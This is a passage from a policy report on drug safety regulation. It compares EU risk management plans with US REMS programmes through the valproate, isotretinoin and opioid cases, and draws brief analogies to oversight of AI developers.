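AESGP also described a problem for drugs with national licences. A company can have only one current plan, but several countries may be assessing it at once. If one authority asks for changes while another approves the earlier version, the company has to start resubmitting. AESGP asked EMA for a central approval like the single assessment of periodic reports.

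### Testing whether a measure works

EU law requires companies, national authorities and EMA to monitor the results of the measures in a plan. The third revision of Module XVI, which took effect on 6 August 2024, gives more detailed advice on this monitoring. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024), an addendum to the module, covers data sources and methods. A company can test results at three levels.

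It starts with whether people received and understood the material. For the invented liver drug, the company could survey a sample of doctors on whether they had received the guide and knew how often to test. Surveys like this are cheap, but the doctors who answer are probably the ones most interested in safety letters, so the results tend to make the measure look more effective than it is.

The next level is behaviour. Researchers can use prescription and laboratory records to find out how many patients had a blood test before treatment and every month afterwards. Records are a more direct measure of what doctors did than surveys, which capture what doctors remember or would like to have done. However, many databases lack important details, such as the reason for a prescription.

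The last level is health, which here means whether fewer patients had liver failure. This is the purpose of the measure, and it is often the hardest of the three levels to test. Suppose 100,000 people take the drug each year and an average of ten have liver failure. If the measure halves the risk, researchers would expect five cases the following year. But if the risk had not changed, there would still be five or fewer cases in about 7% of years by chance. The researchers would need data from several years or several countries to be confident, and by then doctors may have changed their practice for other reasons.

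Success at one level can hide failure at the next. Suppose 80% of doctors receive the guide, 75% of those read it, 60% of those order the monthly tests, and the tests prevent 70% of liver failures among their patients. The measure would then prevent only about 25% of liver failures overall (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.70), but the company could still truthfully report that the guide had reached 80% of doctors.

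The 2024 guidance applies to new measures and new studies, but not immediately to existing ones. If a company amends an existing measure, it should follow the new guidance only where this would probably make the measure more effective without making it unfamiliar to doctors and patients. This caution is sensible, because an improved form may work less well than the old one if clinics don't recognise it.

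### Valproate before 2017

Valproate is an effective epilepsy drug, first sold in France in 1967. Doctors also prescribe it for bipolar disorder. If a woman takes it during pregnancy, her child has about a 10% chance of a malformation such as spina bifida, compared with 2% to 3% for children in general. Between 30% and 40% of exposed children have developmental problems, such as walking and talking late, poor memory and lower intelligence. Regulators could not simply withdraw the drug, because for some patients no other medicine controls the seizures, and an uncontrolled seizure can kill both the woman and her unborn child.

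Valproate is decades older than the EU risk management plan. Its current measures came out of two EU-wide safety reviews, but they use the same tools as a plan, and the companies had to test them in the same way.

The first review began in October 2013 at the request of the British regulator, after new studies of how children exposed to valproate in the womb developed. In November 2014, on PRAC's advice, the national authorities agreed that doctors should not prescribe valproate to girls, pregnant women or women who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed or the patient could not tolerate them. A specialist had to start and supervise treatment, and women taking it had to use effective contraception. The companies wrote to doctors, produced guides for doctors and patients, and had to study how prescribing changed.

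Nearly all of these measures worked by informing people. A doctor who had not read the letter could prescribe as before, and the pharmacist would dispense the drug.

In 2016, the French medicines agency and the national health insurer used insurance records to count the pregnancies exposed to valproate in France between 2007 and 2014. They found 14,322, which led to 8,701 live births. The yearly number of exposed pregnancies fell from 2,316 in 2007 to 1,333 in 2014. If the same share of the 2014 pregnancies ended in a live birth, about 810 exposed babies were born. At the rates above, roughly 80 of them would have had a malformation and 240 to 320 a developmental problem. In 2017, the same two bodies estimated that valproate had caused major malformations in 2,150 to 4,100 children in France since 1967.

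These figures describe the situation before the 2014 measures took effect. Most of the evidence that the measures were failing came from the lowest level of testing. When three British epilepsy charities surveyed women with epilepsy in 2017, 68% of those taking valproate had not received the safety materials the British regulator had issued in early 2016, and 18% did not know that the drug could harm an unborn child. The true figures may have been worse, because a survey by charities probably reaches women better informed than average. British campaigners also complained that some pharmacists split large packs and dispensed the tablets in plain boxes without the manufacturer's leaflet, so that the routine measure failed along with the additional ones.

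### The public hearing and the 2018 programme

In March 2017, the French agency asked for a second EU-wide review because it doubted that the 2014 measures had raised awareness or reduced use enough. The European Medicines Agency, which had been able to hold public hearings on drug safety since the 2012 legislation, held its first one for this review on 26 September 2017. PRAC asked participants what they thought of the risks of valproate in pregnancy and of the existing measures, and what else regulators should do. Patients, mothers of affected children, doctors and pharmacists answered, and several women said that nobody had warned them.

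A hearing is useful for finding out how a measure fails. PRAC could have learned from prescription records that women were still taking valproate, but not that the leaflet was missing from the box. A hearing can't show how common an experience is, because the people who come are not a random sample.

PRAC recommended much stricter rules in February 2018, the national authorities endorsed them in March by a majority vote, and the European Commission made them binding on 31 May. The new rules turned most of the advice into conditions:

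| | From November 2014 | From May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder during pregnancy | Only if other treatments had failed or the patient could not tolerate them | Banned |
| Epilepsy during pregnancy | Same condition | Banned unless there is no suitable alternative |
| Girls and women who could become pregnant | Same condition, with effective contraception | Only within a pregnancy prevention programme |
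| Checks | A specialist starts and supervises treatment | Also pregnancy tests, a specialist review at least once a year, and a form on the risks to complete at each review |
| Packaging | Stronger warnings in the leaflet | Also a visual warning on the box and a card attached to it |

The card is meant to prompt the pharmacist to raise the subject each time a woman collects the drug. The yearly form creates a record, so an inspector or researcher can check whether the conversation took place. Three and a half years had passed since the 2014 agreement. More than two of those years went by before a national authority asked for a second review, which then took regulators about 14 months.

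### What happened after 2018

Shahab Abtahi and colleagues (2023) used health records from several European countries to compare trends before and after the 2018 measures. The records covered about 9.7 million girls and women of childbearing age, of whom 69,533 had used valproate. The share of women taking the drug fell by 11% in Spain, 8% in the Italian region of Tuscany and 6% in the United Kingdom, but the decline in the Netherlands was too small to distinguish from chance. The number of women starting valproate did not fall faster than before. Less than a quarter of prescriptions coincided with recorded contraception, and that share rose only in the Netherlands.

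The contraception figure is probably too low, because many records leave out contraceptives that women buy on their own or get from a clinic elsewhere. Even so, the lack of an increase in most places suggests that doctors had not changed their practice much. Abtahi and colleagues concluded that the measures had a small effect.

Their results on pregnancies were mixed. The pregnancy rate among women taking valproate fell in Spain, Tuscany and the Netherlands, but rose in the British records. English national data, which link prescriptions to maternity records, show a fall instead, from 68 women who received valproate while pregnant between April and September 2018 to 17 between October 2021 and March 2022. The national data cover far more of the population and a longer period, so they are the better guide to England. For valproate, the number of exposed pregnancies is also a good substitute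 for measuring harm, because such a large share of exposed children are harmed. The two British results show how much a test of effectiveness can depend on the choice of database.

The United Kingdom, by then outside the EU system, adopted stricter rules. Since October 2023, pharmacists have had to dispense valproate in the manufacturer's original full pack, except in rare cases, so that patients don't receive it in plain boxes. Since January 2024, doctors have not been allowed to start anyone under 55, male or female, on the drug unless two specialists independently agree that no other treatment is effective or tolerable, or that the reproductive risks do not apply.

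The restriction covers men because of a study that regulators required after the 2018 review, on whether valproate could also harm the children of men who took it. Using registers in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the companies found developmental disorders in about 5% of children whose fathers had taken valproate in the three months before conception, compared with about 3% of those whose fathers had taken one of two other epilepsy drugs. In January 2024, PRAC described this as a potential risk and recommended precautions, including specialist supervision and advice on contraception for men. Later that year, Jakob Christensen and colleagues found no clear increase in Danish register data. The evidence is still uncertain, but this part of the system worked as intended. Regulators identified a gap, required a study, and took proportionate steps when the study suggested a risk.

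In August 2025, the European Medicines Agency published general guidance on medicines that can harm an unborn child. It describes the available tools and lets companies use them separately or combine them into a pregnancy prevention programme.

Doctors had known since the 1980s that valproate could cause malformations, and the 2014 measures addressed the right risk with mostly correct advice. The measures failed because regulators had too little information about whether the advice was reaching women, and because they included no step to stop a prescription when it was not. Similarly, an AI developer that reports only which safeguards it has introduced gives readers too little information to judge whether those safeguards work.

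### What the 2026 law changes

The EU has just replaced the laws behind these instruments. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enter into force on 23 December. Most of their provisions will apply from December 2028, and companies will work under the present rules until then.

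The main change to risk management plans concerns copies of existing drugs. Under the text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, after negotiators reached agreement, the maker of a generic or a biosimilar (a close copy of a biological medicine) no longer has to submit a plan if the original product has no additional risk minimisation measures and its licence was not withdrawn before the copy's maker applied. Under the same conditions, the plan for a product that relies on an original but differs from it, for instance in strength or in how patients take it, has to cover only the differences.

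This exemption removes documents that would mostly repeat the original company's plan, and its conditions exclude the difficult cases. Valproate has additional measures, so a company with a new generic version would still need a plan. If the original product has left the market, there may be no company left to maintain the plan that the other companies relied on.

The reform changes periodic reports less. DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), an overview by the Commission's health department, does not list them among the reform's changes. EMA will also keep PRAC, the committee that assesses them. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that PRAC and the main scientific committee will be the only two committees EMA keeps for human medicines. For drugs with national licences, the coordination group of national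 authorities will still rely on PRAC's assessment when it approves risk management systems and monitors whether they work.

### The antimicrobial stewardship plan

The new law also creates a plan for antibiotic resistance, a harm that ordinary drug safety handles badly. Each use of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria an advantage over other bacteria. The patient may recover without side effects, while someone who never took the drug later catches an infection that it no longer cures. EMA's definition of a risk minimisation measure covers adverse reactions and their effect on the patient, so resistance falls largely outside it. Valproate also harms someone other than the person who takes it, but the child is exposed in the womb and doctors can identify the exposure. With resistance, it is usually impossible to tell whose treatment caused which infection.

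A company that applies for a licence for an antimicrobial will have to include a stewardship plan that sets out measures to limit resistance and explains how the company will monitor and report resistance. The regulator must review the plan and impose obligations on the company if the measures are unsatisfactory. An earlier version of the text made this review optional.

Several fixed rules accompany the plan. Patients will need a prescription for all antimicrobials except some that they apply to the skin or other surfaces. Packs that pharmacists hand directly to patients must match the usual dose and length of treatment, so that fewer people have leftover tablets to take later or give away. Companies must provide educational material for health professionals and an awareness card for patients. In a separate environmental assessment, they must evaluate whether making, using and disposing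 of the drug could lead to resistant bacteria, including at factories outside the EU.

The stewardship plan is a closer precedent for AI misuse than the ordinary risk management plan, because the victims of a fraud or cyberattack are usually not the model's users either. The company has to monitor a harm across the whole population, even though it can't trace individual cases to its product and competitors' products contribute to the same harm. The comparison is limited because people who misuse AI choose to do so, whereas bacteria evolve without intent and most people who contribute to resistance are following a doctor's instructions. Stewardship plans are also untested. The first will probably arrive around the end of 2028, and it will take years of resistance data to find out whether they help.

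## The US REMS

Almost every new medicine in the EU has a risk management plan, but the FDA requires a REMS only for the few drugs with a serious risk that the label can't manage alone. Of the 312 programmes the FDA had ever approved, 67 were active in 2024, according to *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024), an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The number of active programmes changes as the FDA adds some and ends others, such as the one for the schizophrenia drug clozapine in 2025.

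A REMS is also narrower than an EU plan. The company has to reduce only one or a few specific risks, not list every safety concern or fill every gap in knowledge. However, the FDA can make the company control who gets the drug. Under the strictest kind of REMS, a pharmacist cannot dispense the drug until the doctor and patient have completed the required steps, a barrier that the first European measures for valproate lacked.

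### When the FDA can require one

Congress created the REMS in 2007 by adding section 505-1 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. The FDA can require a REMS before or after approval if it determines that the drug's benefits would not otherwise be sure to outweigh its risks. Before approval, it must consider six factors:

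- how many people are likely to use the drug
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug is likely to help
- how long patients will take it
- how serious the known or possible harms are, and how often such patients suffer them anyway
- whether the active ingredient is new

To require a REMS after approval, the FDA also needs new safety information. This can come from a trial, a case report, a study, a published article or the FDA's own monitoring of health data. It must concern either a serious risk or whether an existing REMS works. The FDA must have learned of the risk since it approved the drug or, if the drug already has a REMS, since it required the REMS or received the last assessment. A new analysis of old data is enough.

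A serious risk is one that could lead to death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or that could require treatment to prevent one of these. Harm from a deliberate overdose or drug abuse also counts, so the REMS is better suited than the periodic report to dealing with misuse.

The FDA required 74 of the first 199 programmes before drug approval and 125 afterwards, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The 125 include programmes for drugs that already had similar restrictions when the law took effect.

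Once the FDA tells a company that a drug on the market needs a REMS, the company normally has 120 days to propose one, though the FDA can set a shorter deadline if public health requires it. The FDA then has 180 days to act on the proposal. The company can ask a board of government scientists and doctors to review particular elements of the REMS, but not the decision to require one.

### The possible elements

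The mildest element is a medication guide, a handout in plain language that patients receive with the drug. The FDA can also require a communication plan, under which the company writes to doctors or informs them through professional societies. For drugs with a serious risk of overdose or abuse, the agency has been able since 2018 to require a safe means of disposal or special packaging, such as packs that hold only a few days' supply.

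The strictest measures are the six elements to assure safe use, which the FDA can combine. The examples below draw on the FDA's *What's in a REMS?* and *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers need special training, experience or certification | A doctor takes a course, passes a test and agrees to counsel patients |
| Pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug need certification | A pharmacy trains its staff and checks that the prescriber is certified |
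| Patients can get the drug only in certain settings | Only hospitals and infusion centres give Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug that can cause life-threatening reactions during infusion |
| Patients get the drug only with evidence that it is safe for them to use | A negative pregnancy test |
| Each patient has regular monitoring | Eye tests for a drug that can damage sight |
| Each patient joins a registry | The company follows patients during treatment and sometimes afterwards |

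The FDA can impose these elements only on an effective drug that it would otherwise reject or withdraw, and only to reduce a specific serious risk listed on the label. If it first approved the drug without them, it must also find that milder elements are not enough.

Restrictions can keep patients from a drug they need, so the law limits the burden. The elements must be proportionate to the risk and must not make access unduly difficult, particularly for people with life-threatening diseases or functional limitations and people in rural areas. As far as practicable, they must also match the elements for similar drugs and fit the systems that pharmacies and wholesalers already use. The FDA must publish each element and explain how it will reduce the risk within 30 days of imposing it.

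Restricted supply can also protect a company from competition, because a generic manufacturer needs samples of the original drug for its tests. The law forbids companies to use REMS restrictions to block or delay a generic, and selling samples to a competitor does not violate a company's REMS. The generic manufacturer can share the original company's system or run a separate one that is equally safe.

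At first, most programmes only provided information. Of the 199 that the FDA approved by the end of 2011, 119 had a medication guide as their main element, 48 had a communication plan and 32 had elements to assure safe use. The FDA had required a REMS for every drug with a medication guide, but it changed this policy in 2011. By the end of that year, it had ended 100 programmes, 92 of which consisted only of a guide. These closures were the main reason the number of programmes fell. About 75 remained in late 2014, and 39 of them had elements to assure safe use, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

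### From prescriber to patient

Isotretinoin is a treatment for severe acne that can cause severe birth defects. All the companies that sell it in the United States share one programme, iPLEDGE. Its main restrictions have been in place since 2006, when they were part of a Risk Minimization Action Plan, the forerunner of the REMS. Lippmann, in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, a presentation for drug companies by an FDA lawyer, lists a negative pregnancy test before each prescription as a possible response to such a risk. In iPLEDGE, the test is one step in a longer process:

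1. The doctor enrols in the programme and agrees to follow its rules, and so becomes a certified prescriber.
2. The pharmacy appoints a representative, who enrols it and makes sure that the staff follow the procedures. Wholesalers ship the drug only to certified pharmacies.
3. The doctor explains the risks to the patient, who signs a form, and then registers the patient.
4. A patient who could become pregnant takes a pregnancy test before each prescription, and the doctor enters the result in the programme's system.
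5. The pharmacist checks the system for an authorisation. Without one, the patient doesn't get the drug. With one, the pharmacist dispenses no more than a 30-day supply.
6. The patient needs a new prescription and a new authorisation for the next month. If a patient becomes pregnant, the doctor reports it to the programme.

The main advantage of this system over a letter or a guide is that a doctor who has never heard of the risk cannot use it to get the drug to a patient. Each step also leaves a record, so the companies know how many people take the drug and how often the system refuses an authorisation. The system can't check what patients do at home, such as whether they use contraception or share their tablets.

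Under the FDA's *REMS Document Technical Conformance Guide* (2023), the template for these programmes, the company rather than the FDA must ensure that every participant complies, including doctors and pharmacists. The company may have to audit pharmacies, for example, and can remove one that breaks the rules. Restricted access to an AI model would probably have to work the same way, with the regulator supervising the developer and the developer supervising its customers.

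### Assessments, changes and penalties

A REMS assessment covers whether the safety measures work, unlike a periodic report, which covers the drug itself. A company with a brand-name drug must submit an assessment within 18 months of the programme's approval, another within three years and another in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more, and often requires them every six or 12 months for the riskiest drugs. After three years, the FDA can end the assessments if the company has identified the serious risks and is managing them adequately.

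The FDA can also require an extra assessment of whether the programme needs changing, and the company must usually submit one when it applies for a new use of the drug. A generic manufacturer that shares a programme with the original company generally contributes data instead of filing its own report.

The company must assess how far the programme and each of its elements are meeting each goal, or whether the goals or elements need to change. The law does not prescribe a method, so the FDA works out an assessment plan with the company and includes it in the letter approving the programme. The plan lists the data the FDA wants, such as the number of patients in a registry or the results of a survey.

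If an assessment shows a problem, the FDA can give the company 120 days to propose a change that would make the drug safer or reduce the burden on health care. The company can also propose a change at any time, including removing an element, if it gives adequate reasons. The FDA has 180 days to decide, or 60 days for a minor change. Such changes are common. When the FDA launched its public dashboard in 2023, it had approved nearly 300 programmes and more than 700 modifications. The FDA can also release a drug from its REMS entirely once the drug no longer needs one.

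A company that violates its REMS may not ship the drug across state lines. The FDA can also declare the drug misbranded and impose fines. In 2013, the maximum fine was $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, rising to $10 million for continued violations.

### The Inspector General's review

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the latest assessments of 49 programmes for brand-name drugs and for isotretinoin, and the FDA's reviews of them. Ten assessments were three to 70 days late. In 23, the company had left out information the FDA had asked for in the assessment plan. One company, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost their certification for breaking the rules. The FDA's reviewers recommended telling only six of the 23 companies that their assessments were incomplete.

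The FDA's conclusions on whether the programmes had met all their goals were as follows:

| Main element | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication guide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

More than seven programmes may have protected patients, because a programme with several goals fell short if it missed one. The most common failing was that patients or prescribers did not know enough about the risk, but a pharmacist can still refuse to dispense a drug to a patient who would do badly in a survey about it. More ambitious goals may partly explain why the strictest programmes scored worst. It is more worrying that the FDA had no clear answer on whether 21 of the 49 programmes met their goals, including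 ten of the 19 with elements to assure safe use.

Missing data was the most common reason the FDA could not tell whether a programme had met its goals, and poor surveys were another. Suppose a company surveys 50 patients at random and 40 of them (80%) know the main risk. The true share could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the survey would not show whether the programme had met a target of 80%. Many of the real surveys also relied on whichever patients were easiest to reach. The FDA contributed to the problem by not specifying in its assessment plans how many people a company should survey.

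Problems also tended to persist. The FDA had found 22 deficiencies in the previous assessments of 11 programmes, and 19 of them remained in the next assessments. This may be partly because the FDA's feedback came late. It aimed to finish a review within 60 days when it was not discussing changes with the company, but missed this target for 28 of 29 assessments.

The FDA was also required to evaluate at least one drug's elements to assure safe use each year, but between 2008 and 2011 it evaluated only isotretinoin's. It lacked data on how people had used isotretinoin before the restrictions, and it could not separate the effect of the restrictions from that of other changes.

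The FDA could penalise a company for a late assessment or for omitting something the law required, but not for leaving out data requested only in the assessment plan. A company could therefore file on time, comment on each goal as the law required, and omit the figures the FDA needed to check those comments. An AI misuse report would have the same weakness if the law required the report but not the figures in it. The FDA had also failed to use the powers it did have, taking no action over the ten late assessments or over seven that lacked an evaluation the law required.

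### The FDA's reply and its later guidance

The review made seven recommendations, and the FDA agreed with six. Those six included finding better methods than surveys, asking companies for missing data and reviewing assessments on time. The seventh was to ask Congress for the power to enforce assessment plans. The FDA neither accepted nor rejected it, but said it should be considered if there was another opportunity to change the law. The agency also said that measuring the effect of a REMS would always be difficult, and that it had lacked the experience and data to evaluate one programme every year. In 2016, Congress replaced the yearly evaluation with a periodic one.

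The FDA had promised guidance on goals and how to measure them. Its draft guidance, *REMS Assessment* (2019), advises companies to plan the assessment while they design the programme. If a company can't measure the main goal directly, it should set objectives it can measure. It should then measure results at the same levels as in the EU, from awareness to behaviour to health, and check whether the programme is operating properly. Where possible, it should decide in advance what result would count as success.

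The draft illustrates this with an invented heart drug, Drug X. In trials, up to 10% of patients had a serious neurological reaction within 30 minutes of an infusion. Doctors could treat the reaction with a steroid injection if they noticed it in time. The programme's goal is to prevent lasting damage. Its objectives are that doctors know the symptoms, that they watch each patient for at least 30 minutes with the steroid at hand, and that every patient who reacts joins a registry so that nobody gives them the drug again. The company counts the certified prescribers and the prescriptions from uncertified ones, tests what prescribers know, and reports after six months, after a year and then annually.

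Companies should also measure the burden on health care and on patients' access to the drug. A drop in the number of people taking a drug after restrictions begin is hard to interpret, because the programme may be keeping it from patients it would harm, patients it would help, or both. Counts of harm can also mislead. If a programme requires doctors to report reactions, the number of reports may rise even as the drug becomes safer. The draft therefore advises companies not to rely on any single measure.

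The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in May 2026, and companies do not have to follow it. Another FDA draft, *REMS Logic Model* (2025), gives companies a framework for linking a programme's goals to its design and assessment from the start.

The FDA has also changed how it reviews REMS assessments. Its internal procedure, *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024), requires staff to check each assessment for missing information within 15 days and write to the company within 30 days if they find a gap. Staff have 180 days from receipt to finish the review, three times the earlier target. They must consider whether the programme is meeting its goals, whether it needs changing and whether the drug still needs a REMS. If a programme keeps missing its goals, they also consider whether to refer it to a senior oversight committee.

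The procedure treats the data in the assessment plan as required information. But if a company ignores a letter about missing data, staff only discuss what to do next, and section 505-1 still has no provision for enforcing assessment plans.

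## What the fentanyl and clozapine programmes found, and what regulators did

A REMS assessment protects patients only if someone acts on it, and two American programmes have enough public records to check whether anyone did. In the programme for fast-acting fentanyl, the companies' own data indicated by the end of 2015 that about half of the patients should not have been taking the drug, but doctors did not have to document each patient's tolerance until 2021. In the programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic, pharmacists were supposed to confirm a recent blood test before supplying the drug. After seven company reports, the FDA still could not tell whether the programme was preventing harm, and it ended the programme in 2025.

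### Who was supposed to get fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. The fast-acting products are tablets, lozenges, films and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for breakthrough cancer pain, which flares up despite a patient's regular opioids, and only for patients who are already opioid-tolerant. Those patients have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer. For anyone else, any dose can slow breathing enough to kill.

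The FDA approved the REMS in December 2011, and it started in March 2012. All the manufacturers shared one programme. Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and become certified, and each patient signed an agreement with the doctor. After five years the programme had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients. A joint industry group reported to the FDA after six months, after a year and then annually.

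Outsiders know what these reports contained mainly because of a freedom of information request. In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues analysed 4,877 pages of reports, FDA reviews and letters from 2012 to 2017. The FDA released 1,065 of those pages only after the researchers appealed against its redactions.

### What prescribers knew and what they did

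The industry group surveyed about 300 prescribers and similar numbers of pharmacists and patients for each annual report. After one year, 87% of prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drug, and after five years 92% did.

In August 2015, the FDA asked the companies to check insurance claims as well. The companies found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not filled a prescription for at least seven days of sufficiently strong opioids just before they received fentanyl. A more detailed analysis a year later found that the share was between 35% and 55%, depending on the product.

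Claims data can miss opioids that a patient paid for in cash or received in hospital, and the FDA later asked the companies to validate their method. But these gaps would have to be very large to bring 51% down to an acceptable level. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) gives a lower but still alarming figure from the same year's report, 42% of patients at their first fentanyl prescription.

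Several explanations could reconcile the surveys with the claims. Only about 6% of the prescribers the companies contacted answered before the surveys closed, and they may have been unusually careful. Some doctors also knew the rule and broke it. And a survey counts each doctor equally, so if a few badly informed doctors write a large share of the prescriptions, most doctors can know the rule while many patients still get the wrong drug.

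There is direct evidence that doctors knowingly departed from the label on a related point, by prescribing fentanyl for long-term pain in patients without cancer. This is legal, but it went against the programme's training. In the second, third and fourth annual reports, between 34% and 39% of prescribers said they did this. When finally surveyed about their reasons, they most often said that the drug worked, that it worked quickly and that other medicines had failed. More training would probably not have changed these doctors' minds.

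In the fifth year, the companies stopped asking prescribers in the survey whether they used the drug for such pain and asked instead whether the label allowed it. Only 18% got this wrong. A reader who compared that figure with the previous year's 34% might conclude that prescribing had improved, but the new question measured only whether prescribers knew what the label allowed.

The FDA had made a similar substitution in the programme itself. Under the original agreement form, the doctor declared that the patient was opioid tolerant. Companies and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement. After the one-year report, the FDA changed the declaration so that doctors only had to state that they understood what opioid tolerance meant. Unlike the original declaration, this statement couldn't be checked against the patient's records.

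### Who checked the prescribers

The industry group was also responsible for enforcing the rules. Its plan let it warn, suspend or remove prescribers, and counted prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance as a violation. Yet through the fifth annual report, Rollman and colleagues found no record of any such violation or of any prescriber being removed for inappropriate prescribing. By then, the group had submitted the claims data in which thousands of patients were not opioid-tolerant.

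The group looked for violations in calls to its help line, reports from its contractors and member companies, and the programme's own database. These sources were unlikely to reveal this kind of violation, because a doctor who prescribes wrongly has no reason to phone the manufacturer about it. The group could therefore report a clean record without hiding anything.

It also had little incentive to look harder, since each prescription it stopped was a lost sale for one of its members. In May 2019, a federal jury convicted executives of Insys, which made one of the programme's fentanyl products, of racketeering conspiracy in a case about bribing doctors to prescribe it. The companies were in effect evaluating their own programme, and the best evidence against it came from insurance data that they analysed only because the FDA told them to. A regulator that receives an AI developer's count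 of banned accounts likewise needs to ask where the developer looked.

### Four rounds of requests

The FDA noticed most of these problems. It generally responded by asking for more data:

| Company report | Evidence on patients without tolerance | FDA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 14% of prescribers thought such patients could take the drug | August 2014: track and penalise doctors who prescribe to them |
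| December 2014 | 15% of prescribers thought so; no violations reported | August 2015: analyse insurance claims |
| December 2015 | About half of patients were not tolerant | November 2016: analyse the claims in more detail |
| December 2016 | 35% to 55% of patients, depending on the product | December 2017: programme is failing; validate the method and analyse harms |

Each request was reasonable on its own. But the FDA's replies took seven to 11 months, so the companies often had only weeks or a few months to respond before the next report was due. In its last reply, the FDA concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives", but still asked for further analysis.

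One reason for the delay is that nobody had decided in advance what result would count as failure. The FDA and the companies had agreed that 65% correct answers on the surveys represented adequate understanding, but Rollman and colleagues found no numerical benchmark for the programme's goal of reducing harm. Without one, there was always another analysis that might clarify the results. If the FDA had set a limit of, say, 10% of patients without tolerance, and had written down what would follow if the companies exceeded it, the discussion in 2016 would have been about the remedy.

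The evidence on harm was unclear. Of the 291 deaths associated with the drugs in the companies' data, only 4% definitely involved an unapproved use. The share could be as high as 57%, but nearly all of that figure consists of deaths for which nobody knew why the patient was taking fentanyl. The FDA's own analysis suggested that abuse had risen relative to the number of prescriptions, but the agency later realised that the data were inflated.

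The programme may also have done some good. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) compared prescribing before and after it began. According to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019), total prescriptions fell in the first year and then rose to near their earlier level. It also reported that prescriptions for patients without known tolerance dropped by 22.5%, and then by about 2% a month, which compounds to about 21% a year. If both results are right, a growing share of the drug went to patients who could take it safely. The programme may not have caused all of that improvement, because American doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids in general. The improvement is also compatible with the figures from Rollman and colleagues, since the share of patients without known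 tolerance, about half in 2015, could have been even higher before the programme.

### The patient registry

The FDA took the problem to an advisory committee in August 2018, and Rollman and colleagues submitted their early findings to it. They published their paper in February 2019, and a month later the FDA announced that it would require changes. It approved the new programme in December 2020. According to FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021*, the changes were fully in force by the date in the title. That was more than five years after the companies first reported that about half of the patients were not tolerant.

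Under the new rules, described in FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*, the doctor must document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription. The pharmacy must check whether that tolerance has changed each time it dispenses the drug. Every outpatient also joins a registry, which the FDA uses with other sources to monitor accidental exposure, misuse, addiction and overdose. The programme now records each patient's tolerance, whereas the old one relied mostly on what doctors knew.

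The FDA also dropped the goal of supplying the drug "only to appropriate patients". It explained that the programme was meant to ensure that patients were tolerant to opioids, not necessarily to prevent unapproved uses. The Inspector General objected that doctors might take the new wording as permission to prescribe fentanyl for ordinary pain. The FDA's position is defensible, since tolerance determines whether a dose is likely to stop someone's breathing. But the programme had originally aimed to reduce addiction and abuse as well, and a tolerant patient can still become addicted or sell the drug.

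### The Inspector General's review of the opioid programmes

The 2020 review also covered a much larger programme, for long-acting opioids such as extended-release oxycodone. By 2017 the programme included 67 drugs from 33 companies. Its main measure was voluntary training for prescribers, which the companies paid for.

This programme did have numerical targets, and the companies missed all of them. They were supposed to train 80,000 prescribers within two years of the training becoming available, 160,000 within three and 192,000 within four. They trained 37,512, 66,881 and 88,316, less than half the target each time. The companies said that many other opioid courses had appeared and that doctors could not tell which ones belonged to the REMS. The FDA did not treat the shortfall as a violation, and when it revised the programme in 2018, it kept the training voluntary. A target is therefore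 not enough unless the regulator has also decided what happens when a company misses it.

The FDA could not tell whether the programme had reduced harm, either. Overdoses and other bad outcomes had fallen, but both they and prescribing were already falling before the programme began. The 2018 revision replaced the goal of reducing harm with the goal of educating prescribers and informing patients. The new goal is easier to measure, but a programme can meet it without preventing any overdoses.

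The FDA's late reviews delayed corrections to the reports. In July 2016, more than a year after receiving the third annual report, the FDA told the companies to find other data and use different methods. The next report was due five weeks later, so the companies used the same methods. The FDA had not finished reviewing that report when another arrived in June 2017. It then commented on both together, so the companies could not correct the faults in the earlier one until the report that followed these two.

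The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that REMS were not well suited to dealing quickly with the opioid crisis, and made four recommendations:

| Recommendation | FDA's reply |
|---|---|
| Use the fentanyl registry to watch for unapproved uses and unsafe switches between products | Agreed |
| Make training compulsory for opioid prescribers | Refused |
| Review assessments on time and use information on how companies promote the drugs | Agreed, and set up a working group |
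| Seek simpler powers to fine companies that violate a REMS | Neither agreed nor refused; promised a working group |

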